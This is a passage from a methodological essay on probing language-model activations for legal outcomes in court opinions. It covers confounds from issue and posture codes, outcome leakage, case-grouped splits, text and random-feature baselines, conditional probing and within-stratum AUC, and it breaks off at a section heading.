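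The schemes code criminal cases differently, and a researcher who wants to compare only disputes about searches in the illustrative corpus needs a code for the procedural question. A code for the offence would group a dispute over a search with a dispute over a sentence if both arose from drug prosecutions. About 15% of Songer cases have two equally important issues, so a researcher who keeps only one code for each case loses the other issue.

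Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec tested the machine codes against Songer's. The two sets of codes matched on the broad issue area in 90.2% of opinions, but on the finer issue code in only 54.1%. For the disposition, they matched on the exact code in 87.0% and on which side won in 92.9%. Agreement was lower for the codes closest to procedural posture, at 76.9% for threshold issues and 55.8% for what the case was appealed from.

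Some of the disagreements are probably errors in the Songer database. When Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec compared both databases with the federal courts' administrative records, the machine codes did slightly better than Songer's on the issue in civil cases (87.0% against 85.6%) and on dispositions (88.9% against 88.3%), but worse on the type of court the appeal came from (89.0% against 96.6%).

Wrong issue codes leave much of the confounding in place. Suppose a coder assigns the wrong issue to a random 10% of the opinions in the illustrative corpus. The group coded as employment then contains 360 employment opinions (216 wins and 144 losses) and 60 search opinions (12 wins and 48 losses). Employment opinions make up 95% of the group's 228 wins and 75% of its 192 losses. The difference in means within the group therefore includes 0.20 of the topic gap, nearly half of the 0.42 included when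 there is no control for issue. If the topic gap has length 6 and the content vector length 1, as before, a change of topic still moves the score about seven times as far as a change of outcome.

In that example, 14% of the opinions coded as employment are about something else. In the machine-coded database, 27% of the opinions in the civil rights area belong elsewhere according to Songer's coding, and the largest group of these, about a third, are economic disputes. Broad codes cause the same difficulty even when they are correct. The economic area includes subjects from taxes to personal injury, so a probe could use the differences between them even within that one area.

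Real labelling errors vary with topic and posture. The machine codes found 98% of Songer's criminal cases but 58% of its First Amendment cases and 40% of its due process cases. The model's errors on mixed dispositions tended to favour the appellant, and its errors on procedural dispositions tended to favour the other side, which makes the label itself depend on posture.

A researcher who needs better posture codes could train a model to produce them. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) turned the variables of the SCDB and the Songer Database into 260 classification tasks. Small models fine-tuned for these tasks were more accurate than the commercial models of early 2025, and a few hundred labelled examples were usually enough. The researcher would still have to check the model's codes by hand on a separate sample. *Lawma* mentions the standard of review as a difficult label,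 because the coder has to know the standards and follow the procedural history.

### Removing the answer from the text

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, of which only 12 did. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict. Şulea and colleagues may have had this problem when they predicted French court rulings with an F1 score of 96%. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) notes that their input was the entire case description, not only the facts, so it could easily have leaked the result. Şulea and colleagues knew of the risk and examined how much of the judge's reasoning they needed to mask, but attributed their high scores to the predictability of the court.

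A text can contain the label without announcing it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) covers predicting which statutes apply to a case, but the case descriptions in two datasets sometimes cited those statutes by number. Every number in the text was therefore masked, which also removes dates and sums of money. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) discusses leakage in benchmarks built from court registries and includes a prompt that asks a model to predict the result from the facts of the case, then supplies the court's decision.

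A text limited to the facts can still reveal the outcome, particularly if a language model extracted them. The guidelines for the UK tribunal study include an example in which the statement of facts mentions that the claim "was struck out". Under these guidelines, annotators mark whether the facts, the description of the claim, both or neither reveal the outcome. Any probing study could add a similar check on a random sample of a few hundred texts with little effort.

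The passages to remove from an American opinion include the disposition at the end, any announcement of it in the introduction, and the headnotes, which are a publisher's summaries of the legal points. Remarks such as "the district court erred" also reveal the result. Separate opinions need checking too, since a dissent usually argues for the opposite outcome. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found about 8,000 dissents and concurrences that digitisation had merged into majority opinions.

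The researcher should delete these passages before running the language model. Excluding their tokens from the average afterwards is not enough, because any later token's vector can carry information from an earlier "we reverse". An announcement in the final sentence is less harmful because it can affect only the tokens that follow it.

It is harder to decide how much text to remove. The sentence "A jury could find that the stated reason was a pretext" nearly states that Orlov wins, but it is also the court's assessment of her evidence. A researcher should keep it if the probe is meant to detect that assessment, but should delete everything after the statement of facts when testing whether the facts alone indicate the outcome.

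Replacing names such as "Orlov" and "Fenwick Freight" with neutral placeholders removes the easiest way to identify a case and makes it harder for the language model to recall a famous one. Removing judges' names also helps. But a dispatcher denied a promotion after eleven years is still recognisable without her name, so masking cannot replace a split by case. Some names also indicate the topic. "United States" as a party often means the case is a prosecution, so masking it hides one sign of the topic and leaves the others. The same masking rule has to apply to winning and losing opinions, or the placeholders themselves will predict the label.

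### Choosing the negative examples

The corpus must also include texts without the label, and choosing them carelessly creates a new confound. The Overrule dataset contains sentences from court opinions, labelled by whether they overrule an earlier decision. Attorneys chose the positive examples by hand, and the negative ones are a random sample. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) reproduces one of each. In the positive example, a court approves the decision of one district court and disapproves those of another. The negative example describes finding a syringe in a purse during a vehicle search. A reader can tell them apart without knowing what overruling is, because only the positive example is about court decisions.

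Belew fine-tuned four language models on 2,000 of these sentences and tested them on 400 others. All four had F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.97, including a general model with no special training on legal text. In one of the misclassified sentences, a court followed its own precedent by rejecting a constitutional challenge on the same grounds as earlier ones, but a model trained on legal texts gave the sentence a 99% probability of overruling. One error proves little, but we would expect it from a classifier that partly detects discussion of precedent.

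Better negatives would be sentences in which a court discusses a precedent and follows it, or distinguishes it by explaining why it does not apply. In CaseHOLD, another dataset that Belew used, a model must choose which of five summaries of a ruling belongs to a citation, and the wrong answers were selected for their similarity to the right one. The same four models scored between 0.62 and 0.69 on this task. The tasks differ in other ways, so the similarity of the wrong answers may explain only part of the drop.

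For a label such as "the claimant wins", the negatives are the opinions in which the claimant loses, and they usually outnumber the wins. Discarding losses at random until the classes are equal in size leaves the label correlated with topic. If a researcher cut the 640 losses in the illustrative corpus to 360 this way, about a quarter of the remaining losses would still be employment opinions, compared with two thirds of the wins. The researcher has to take issue and posture into account when choosing which losses to keep.

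### Splitting by case

Many corpora contain several texts from one case, often because the researcher has divided long opinions into passages. Suppose a corpus has 20 passages from each of 50 cases, half of which are wins, and a probe has learned only to identify the case. If the researcher randomly assigns 80% of the 1,000 passages to training and the rest to testing, each case has about 16 passages in the training data and 4 in the test data. The probe matches each test passage to its case and outputs that case's training label, so its AUC is close to 1. If the researcher instead trains on 40 whole cases and tests on the other 10, the names and facts in the test passages are new, and the expected AUC is 0.5.

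Medical researchers have measured this effect in real data, with recordings in place of repeated texts and people in place of cases. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, used smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, with at least 100 recordings from each person. They shuffled the diagnoses among the people, giving all of one person's recordings the same random label, and split the data by recording. The classifiers trained on shuffled labels had AUCs centred on 0.95, purely from recognising voices. The AUC with the true diagnoses was in the middle of the range of AUCs from shuffled labels, so there was no sign that the classifier had learned anything about the disease.

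The effect weakened with more people, because individuals became harder to identify. In a test based on tapping the phone's screen, the true diagnoses did give a higher AUC than nearly all the shuffled ones, so that classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. The same check would work on court opinions. If a probe still performs well after the researcher shuffles the outcomes among the cases, it is recognising cases.

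Little and colleagues have argued that splitting by person can be too pessimistic, because when people differ a lot, a classifier may do badly on new people simply from having too few examples to learn from. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) responded in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* with simulated data that contained no disease effect. Splitting by recording gave an AUC of 0.80, and splitting by person gave 0.57. Too little training data could not explain the 0.80, because there was nothing about the disease to learn. In the real recordings, they found signs both that the classifier was recognising people and that it had too little training data. They recommended collecting data from more people while still splitting by person.

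In a LessWrong post, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz gave a language model 92 invented criminal cases and trained probes to predict, after each sentence of its reasoning, whether it was leaning towards guilt or innocence. They used a grouped split, with training sentences from 16 cases and test sentences from other cases. The best probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, predicted the direction correctly for 95% of the sentences, compared with 72% for a linear probe on averaged activations.

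The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Some of the other probes scored only 23% to 33%, apparently because they always gave the same answer. If so, always giving the opposite answer would have scored 67% to 77%, about as well as the linear probe. The 95% is clearly better than that, but one language model wrote all 92 cases, so they may share a style that real cases lack.

A group should contain everything from one dispute. The same dispute can produce an appeals court opinion and a Supreme Court opinion with different citations. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec removed about 8,500 duplicates of opinions that appeared in more than one volume. They also list the two hearings of a reheard case separately, so a researcher should put both in one group before splitting. In Zambrano's custody data, the 18,937 rulings come from 10,306 cases because each child gets a separate ruling, so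 splitting by ruling would put siblings on opposite sides of the split.

### Holding out issues, courts and periods

A split by case leaves the same issues, courts and judges in both the training and test sets. To find out whether a probe depends on those, the researcher has to hold out whole issues, courts or judges.

| Held out | What a good score rules out | Another possible reason for a poor score |
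|---|---|---|
| Cases | Reliance on the names and facts of the training cases | Too few training cases |
| An issue | Reliance on the subjects of the training cases | Courts explain a win differently in the new area of law |
| A court | Reliance on the habits of particular courts and their judges | The new court hears different kinds of case |
| A period | Reliance on wording typical of the training years | The law has changed |

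If a probe trained on search cases ranks employment opinions correctly, it cannot be relying on the difference in subject, because all the test opinions are about employment. It could still be relying on procedural posture, because the two kinds of opinion share some of the vocabulary that describes it. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. JeaniceK and colleagues got mixed to poor results when they applied their legal probes to other kinds of judgment, which could mean that the probes had learned something specific to criminal cases or that the model represents other judgments differently.

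Splitting by judge is difficult because panels of three judges decide most appeals and the panels share members. Holding out a whole circuit avoids most of this overlap, although visiting judges sometimes sit in other circuits. Holding out recent years also helps if the opinions are newer than the language model's training data, because the model cannot have been trained on them or on any commentary about them.

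### How many independent examples there are

A grouped split removes the advantage of recognising cases, but passages from the same case are still not independent. In the example with 10 test cases, suppose five are wins and five are losses, and the probe gives every passage from a case the same arbitrary score. The AUC will be above 0.7 by chance in about 15% of such splits. A researcher who treated the 200 test passages as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.04 and conclude that 0.7 was almost five standard errors above chance.

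Passages from one case usually resemble each other less than that. The usual correction uses the within-case correlation ρ, which is 0 if passages from one case are no more alike than passages from different cases, and 1 if they are identical. With m passages per case, the variance of an average is larger than for independent passages by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

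With 20 passages per case and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 passages are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. The formula is exact for an average over cases of equal size and a rough guide for an AUC. Adding passages from the same cases hardly helps, since even 200 from each of the 50 cases, or 10,000 in total, would be equivalent to just under 100 independent passages. Adding cases helps much more. If the 1,000 passages came from 500 cases, with two from each, they would be equivalent to 667.

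*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) simulated studies of 20 to 80 people with 8 to 30 records each. The records contained no information about the label, and every analysis kept each person's records on one side of the split. The average AUC was close to 0.5, as it should be. But a significance test that treated the records as independent gave a false positive in 70% to 80% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. Resampling whole people instead of records reduced this rate to between 10% and 17%. Shuffling the labels among people and repeating the entire analysis each time gave between 2.5% and 10%. Each rate comes from only 40 to 60 simulated studies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are too large to be chance.

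Repeating the entire analysis includes repeating any choices that depended on the labels. When Alve selected the best of eight classifiers and then shuffled the labels for that classifier only, 24% of the studies with no effect appeared to have one. Repeating the selection after every shuffle reduced this to 4%. A researcher who tries several layers, pooling methods or SAE features and reports the best one is making the same kind of choice, and should repeat it each time they shuffle the outcomes among the cases.

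## Measuring what the confounds predict by themselves

A grouped split stops a probe from scoring well by recognising cases, but the issue and the posture can still predict the outcomes of new cases. To interpret a probe's score, a researcher needs to know how well these and other simple inputs predict the label without the activations.

### Issue and posture codes

The most direct baseline is a classifier that receives only the codes. In the illustrative corpus, a classifier with only the issue codes gives each employment opinion a score of 0.6 and each search opinion a score of 0.2, which are the two win rates. Suppose we draw one winning and one losing opinion at random. The winner is about employment with probability 2/3 and the loser is about a search with probability 3/4, so both are true, and the classifier ranks the pair correctly, half of the time. The two opinions tie if they have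 the same issue, which happens with probability 0.167 for employment and 0.25 for searches. A tie counts as half:

AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.167 + 0.25) = 0.708

The classifier reaches this figure without any of the reasoning text as input. Adding the posture codes for the employment opinions raises its AUC to 0.757. A probe with an AUC of 0.75 on this corpus therefore does no better than this classifier.

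For a fair comparison, the researcher should fit this classifier on the training cases and test it on the same held-out cases as the probe. The classifier should also be able to model interactions between codes. Deferential review favours whichever side won in the court below, so a linear classifier with separate weights for the standard of review and the winner below will miss part of the pattern. Coding errors, which are common for the finer issues, also weaken the baseline. A probe can pick up the correct issue from the text, so it can beat a classifier that relies on miscoded issues even if the probe uses only the issue.

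*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls this kind of baseline a floor and recommends a nested series of floors when no single one is obviously right. For court opinions, the first floor could use only the issue, the second could add the posture, and the third could add the court, judge and year. A probe that beats the last floor uses information that the codes miss, although that information could be about a subject too narrow for the codes to distinguish.

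### Word counts

A word-count baseline uses the text but no activations. The usual version, TF-IDF, counts how often each word or word pair occurs in a document and gives less weight to those that occur in many documents. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the weighted counts.

Garg computed text baselines for several well-known probing results. In one of these studies, probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only short sequences from the conversation text scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so, as Garg notes, the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user.

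The results for truth were more favourable to the probes. A classifier using only the text reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. But when Garg trained the text classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the published probes. The wording that predicts the answer in the first dataset does not help in the second. A legal study could make the same comparison by training both a probe and a word-count classifier on search opinions and testing them on employment opinions. The word-count classifier's accuracy would show how well shared vocabulary, such as the standard of review, predicts the outcome in a new area of law.

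A TF-IDF baseline is harder to interpret than one based on codes because words express a court's reasoning as well as the topic. "No evidence of pretext" is a reason for ruling against an employee, and a TF-IDF classifier can use that phrase. A high TF-IDF score therefore doesn't show that the probe relies on a confound, because the probe could be following the reasoning or detecting familiar phrases, and this test can't distinguish the two.

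A low TF-IDF score also doesn't rule out topic. A language model's activations can represent "dispatcher" and "forklift operator" as similar even if only one of them occurs in the probe's training data, so a probe may just be better than TF-IDF at recognising the subject. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the two methods on responses that flatter or agree with the user. TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes. The paper concludes that the activations contain at least a little structure that the text alone does not reveal. A small gap could also mean that the activations make the same verbal cues easier for a linear classifier to use.

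The text classifier and the activation classifier need the same training texts, because the amount of training data can change the score. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.836 after training on 500 examples and 0.904 after about 5,000. For sentiment, TF-IDF scored 0.83, while a method based on activations scored 0.97. The paper attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

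Another approach is to test on texts whose vocabulary points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query to a language model requires. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for an n-gram classifier and for sentence embeddings. A similar test on court opinions would include ones that discuss pretext at length and then rule for the employer.

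### Random features and random labels

A researcher who selects a few SAE features can compare them with the same number of features picked at random. If the selected features predict the label much better, it matters which features the readout uses. This test is easy to pass, because the selected features are the best of tens of thousands and many of the random ones are inactive on most texts.

Selecting the best of many features can produce a high score by chance when there are few independent texts. Suppose a corpus has one opinion from each of 50 cases, half of them wins, and an SAE has 65,536 features that are pure noise. The best feature would typically have an AUC above 0.8 on those opinions, but its expected AUC on new cases would be 0.5.

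The best of many random directions in activation space can predict a label even in texts from new cases, because each direction overlaps slightly with whatever the activations represent, including the topic. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some parts kept their random starting values or stayed close to them. They then selected the single best feature for tasks such as identifying a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. These features reached an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for those from fully trained SAEs. Finding one feature that predicts a label is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

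A stricter baseline selects the best features from a random dictionary, using the same labels and the same number of features. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used this baseline in a study of clinical-trial prediction. For 46% of the selected SAE features, a short descriptive name predicted where the feature was active. The same was true for 20% of the selected random directions.

Control tasks keep the features and replace the labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them to find out whether a probe reads grammar from the activations or learns it from the training labels. They assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the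 control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether selectivity measures only the probe. The control task assumes that the activations contain no information about the random labels, but they do encode the word's identity, which determines its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are poor imitations of linguistic tasks because their ideal solution is pure memorisation.

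High selectivity does not rule out topic as the explanation, and neither does beating shuffled labels. The closest legal equivalent of a control task assigns each case a random outcome, shared by all its passages. In the illustrative corpus, a probe that detects only the issue would have an AUC of 0.708 on the real outcomes and about 0.5 on the random ones, so it would look selective.

Random labels can instead follow the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could rely on position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another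 shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

With court opinions, issue and posture would take the place of position. If the researcher shuffled the outcomes only within each issue, a probe trained on the shuffled outcomes could still learn that employees usually win, but not which employees win. The gap between its AUC and the real probe's would reflect how much the activations help predict the outcome beyond what the issue predicts.

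### Information beyond a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's score can underestimate how much the activations add to the baseline. Suppose the probe classifies each opinion in the illustrative corpus as "favourable" or "unfavourable" and matches the outcome 70% of the time, whatever the issue. Its AUC is 0.70, slightly below the 0.708 from the issue codes, so subtraction would suggest that the activations add nothing. But the probe is equally accurate within employment opinions, where the issue code can't help predict the outcome. Combining the probe's classification with the issue code gives an AUC of 0.79.

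Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both classifiers. One receives the baseline B alone, and the other receives B and the activations R. The usable information that R adds about the label Y is

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

Each H is an entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label. A classifier that gives the true label probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits, and H is the average loss of the best classifier in a chosen family, such as all linear probes. The restriction matters because an unrestricted classifier could compute anything in the activations from the text itself. A linear probe, by contrast, can use the information in a document but not the same information in an encrypted copy.

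With only the issue code, the best prediction for an employment opinion is a 60% chance of a win. That costs 0.74 bits if the employee wins and 1.32 if she loses, for an average of 0.971. The average for search opinions, with a 20% chance of a win, is 0.722. Over the whole corpus,

H(Y | B) = 0.4 × 0.971 + 0.6 × 0.722 = 0.822 bits

Adding the reading from the activations divides the corpus into four groups.

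| Issue | Reading | Wins | Losses | Average cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Favourable | 168 | 48 | 0.764 |
| Employment | Unfavourable | 72 | 112 | 0.966 |
| Search | Favourable | 84 | 144 | 0.949 |
| Search | Unfavourable | 36 | 336 | 0.459 |

Weighting each group by its size gives H(Y | B, R) = 0.730 bits, so the activations add 0.822 − 0.730 = 0.092 bits. Subtracting separate scores would instead have given −0.01, since the reading alone supplies 0.110 bits and the issue alone 0.121. If the activations contained information only about the issue, conditional probing would give zero.

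Hewitt and colleagues used the method to study which layers of a language model represent parts of speech. With simple subtraction, the information about parts of speech in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in its first contextual layer to 0.16 in its second. When they conditioned on the word itself, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word already supplied. For sentiment, conditioning made almost no difference.

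The result can be negative in practice, even though a classifier could in theory ignore the activations, because a probe with thousands of inputs can overfit and do worse on held-out opinions than the codes alone. The method can also exclude only the confounds that the codes record. If B records only "civil rights", the method attributes any gain from distinguishing employment from voting disputes to the activations.

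The size of the gain also depends on how much remained to be learned. When Garg changed the data in a simulated task, the gain, measured as a share of variance, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the model was still using about the same proportion of what was available. Similarly, a smaller gain in one court than in another may mean only that the first court's opinions reveal less.

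### Predicting the activations from the labels

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction of probing. Their encoding probe uses ridge regression to predict activations from several labelled properties at once. To measure what one property contributes beyond the others, they refit the regression without it and record how much the share of unexplained variance rises.

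They applied it to speech models and to BERT, a text model. In one speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet dropping the speaker from the regression raised the unexplained variance less than dropping the speech sounds did. After the model was trained further to identify speakers, dropping the speaker had the larger effect in the upper layers, leaving almost no variance explained. In BERT, dropping grammatical properties raised the unexplained variance even when the regression kept the words, so the grammatical information did not come only from vocabulary.

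A legal version of the encoding probe would predict the activations from the issue, posture, court, judge, year and outcome. In the simple model described earlier, with a topic gap of length 6 and a content vector of length 1, each property's contribution to the variance of the activations is the squared length times the variance in that property that the other does not explain. The issue contributes 36 × 0.2 = 7.2 and the outcome 1 × 0.192, or about 0.19, so the issue contributes almost 40 times as much. But a probe could still read the outcome perfectly if the activations varied little in that direction for other reasons, so a small contribution does not show that the activations lack information about the outcome.

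The number of values in each block of properties also affects how much that block appears to contribute. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word block from 100 numbers to 25, the block kept only about 57% of its contribution in one speech model. A block of codes for hundreds of judges would have a similar advantage over a single code for the outcome. Comparing the same property across layers or models avoids this problem.

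### Twenty-six trade-secret factors

Zhang and Ashley used both random features and word counts as baselines on legal text. Their labels are 26 factors, which are fact patterns that experts distilled from trade-secret cases and that each favour one side. For example, a plaintiff's lack of security measures favours the defendant. One language model wrote passages of two to four sentences, a second labelled them for all 26 factors, and a third settled disagreements. The corpus has 6,992 passages with a confirmed factor and 901 with none. In a blind human check of 220 passages, 217 of the labels were correct.

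For every factor, a linear probe on the full activation vector had an AUC of 0.998 to 1.000 in each of three models. Zhang and Ashley chose the best of three layers using the test passages, which may have raised the scores slightly but cannot explain why they are so high. A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.86 to 1.00 at the best layer. The next table gives averages over the 26 factors at the middle layer.

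| Features in the readout | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One selected | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

These results cannot be due to chance, since the readouts were trained on nearly 4,000 passages and tested on new ones. But TF-IDF also had a nearly perfect AUC, and Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that one can't use the high scores to separate a factor from the wording that expresses it.

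The corpus does control for business setting. Passages about missing security measures concern biotech reagents, industrial chemicals, aerospace components and other products, and they vary in the kind of information and the style of narration. If each setting is equally common with and without a factor, a probe cannot use the setting to predict the factor. A classifier given only the setting would then have an AUC near 0.5, but the study does not report that baseline.

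The wording of the factor varies less. Three of the four examples that Zhang and Ashley print for missing security measures mention a shared drive with "no access controls". A classifier could learn that phrase and apply it to a new industry without representing the legal point that the plaintiff failed to protect its own secret. The negative examples make this shortcut easier, because most describe a different factor or an ordinary business event.

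Some of the selected features are also broader than the factors they predict. In each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, a single feature best predicted both that the information was available from public sources and that the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum. In Qwen3-1.7B, another feature best predicted both that competitors knew the information and that it could be obtained elsewhere. These features may respond to the general topic of accessible information, as the shared reverse-engineering feature may respond to the topic of reverse engineering. The distinction between the first two factors matters legally because in one the plaintiff published the secret, while in the other it was already in a public source.

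Using several features can recover some of the detail. For the factor that the defendant used restricted materials, one feature gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, and five gave about 0.97. The choice of features was also fairly stable in Qwen3-8B. When Zhang and Ashley resampled the training passages, the sets of five features overlapped enough to meet their threshold for 22 of the 26 factors. The choice therefore does not depend on a few passages, but a feature for a recurring phrase would be just as stable.

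Zhang and Ashley propose tests that address most of these gaps. They suggest matching the lengths of positive and negative passages, since some differ, and varying the wording more. They also suggest changing the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. A word-count classifier should do badly on such pairs, so a probe that still separated them would have to be using more than vocabulary. They also propose applying the existing readouts, without refitting them, to full judicial opinions, where several factors occur together and the evidence for each may be spread across many pages.

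## Comparing texts with the same issue and posture

Baselines show how well the confounds predict the label, but they do not keep the confounds from contributing to a probe's score. A researcher can prevent this by comparing each winning opinion only with losing opinions that have the same issue and posture. Texts that share an issue and posture form a stratum. The pooled AUC uses every pair of a winning and a losing opinion in the corpus, while the within-stratum AUC uses only pairs from the same stratum.

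### One probe with two scores

The 360 wins and 640 losses in the illustrative corpus make 230,400 pairs. Suppose a probe ranks them as follows.

| Winning opinion | Losing opinion | Pairs | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Employment | 38,400 | 16.7% | 60% |
| Search | Search | 57,600 | 25.0% | 60% |
| Employment | Search | 115,200 | 50.0% | 98% |
| Search | Employment | 19,200 | 8.3% | 5% |

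The pooled AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares:

0.417 × 0.60 + 0.500 × 0.98 + 0.083 × 0.05 = 0.744

This is higher than the 0.708 from the issue codes alone, so the probe seems to do slightly better than a topic detector. But half of the pairs compare an employment win with a search loss, where the topic alone gives the right answer. When the topic gives the wrong answer, the probe is nearly always wrong too. Among the 41.7% of pairs that share an issue, the probe is right 60% of the time, a within-issue AUC of 0.60.

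Even an AUC of 0.60 may not reflect the courts' reasoning. A classifier that uses only whether an employment appeal came from summary judgment or a jury verdict has an AUC of 0.79 on the employment opinions. If it gives every search opinion the same score, its AUC on those opinions is 0.5. Employment opinions make up 40% of the same-issue pairs, so the classifier's within-issue AUC is 0.4 × 0.79 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.62. The opinions in each stratum therefore have to share a posture as well as an issue.

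A single average can also hide differences between strata. An AUC of 0.75 for employment and 0.50 for searches would give the same 0.60, even though the probe would do no better than chance on searches. Weighting the two issues equally, instead of by their number of pairs, would give 0.625. It is best to report the AUC for each large stratum and how the average weights them.

### The procedure

With one vector for each opinion, the analysis has six steps.

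1. Use the codes to group the opinions into strata, each with one issue and one posture.
2. Drop any stratum that does not contain both wins and losses.
3. Split the opinions by case into training and test data. In the training data, compute the average vector of each stratum and subtract it from the vectors in that stratum.
4. Fit the probe to the resulting vectors.
5. Score the test opinions, compute the AUC in each stratum, and average the results.
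6. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases in each stratum and repeat steps 3 to 5. Many such shuffles show which AUCs can arise by chance.

The subtraction in step 3, often called demeaning, removes the topic gap from the difference in means. In the simple model used earlier, an opinion's vector is an issue vector, plus the content vector c if the claimant wins. The average employment vector is m_E + 0.6c, because employees win 60% of the time. Subtracting this average leaves employment wins at 0.4c and losses at −0.6c. Subtracting the search average leaves search wins at 0.8c and losses at −0.2c. The difference in means over the whole corpus is then 0.83c, with no topic component.

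Each stratum contributes to this direction in proportion to n·p·(1 − p), where n is its number of opinions and p is its win rate. This is 400 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 96 for employment and 600 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 96 for searches, so the two issues count equally even though there are more search opinions. A stratum in which the claimant always wins would contribute nothing. Step 2 drops it because no method can compare outcomes there. The results therefore apply only to combinations of issue and posture in which both outcomes occur.

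Demeaned scores are not comparable across strata. An employment loss is now at −0.6c and a search loss at −0.2c, although the court rejected the claim in both. Step 5 therefore compares only opinions in the same stratum. With a linear probe, that comparison doesn't require demeaning the test data, because subtracting the same vector from every opinion in a stratum shifts all their scores equally and preserves their order.

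If the averages in step 3 include test opinions, information about those opinions leaks into the training data. Suppose a stratum has one win and one loss, with vectors h₁ and h₂. Subtracting their joint average turns the win into (h₁ − h₂)/2. If the win is in the training data and the loss is in the test data, the training vector now includes the test vector with a minus sign. A probe that learns to give this training vector a high score will tend to give h₂ a low score, which is the correct answer, even if both vectors are noise.

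In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure on models that write code. The label was whether a program passed its tests, and the main confound was problem difficulty. They subtracted each problem's average activation, kept all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split, and compared passing with failing attempts at the same problem. For one model, DiffuCoder-7B, the average within-problem AUC was 0.842. But only 19 of the 120 initial problems had both a passing and a failing attempt.

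### Shuffling within strata

Step 6 shuffles within strata to preserve the link between issue and outcome, which a shuffle over the whole corpus would break. The p-value is then

p = (1 + shuffles with an AUC at least as high) / (1 + all shuffles)

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) used this kind of shuffle to test whether a small language model represents categories of words, swapping category labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and form. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, so a probe had to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

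If a case has several opinions, every shuffle should assign them the same outcome. This is simple when they are all in one stratum, but a case that reached the appeals court twice, first from summary judgment and later from a verdict, belongs to two strata. The researcher can either keep only one of its opinions or shuffle the case only with others that have the same combination of strata.

Each shuffle also requires refitting the probe. Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that they shuffled the labels but kept the original probe's scores, and that they chose the best layer using the same scores they reported. Partly for these reasons, they do not claim that their AUCs are statistically significant.

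The range of scores expected by chance can be wide. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) studied conflicts between a language model's memory and its prompt. In one matched comparison, a probe reached an AUC of 0.98 at one layer but 0.53 at another. At two other layers with high AUCs, the probe beat the shuffled-label baseline but not the random-direction baseline, so the paper does not count those scores as evidence.

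### How quickly the opinions run out

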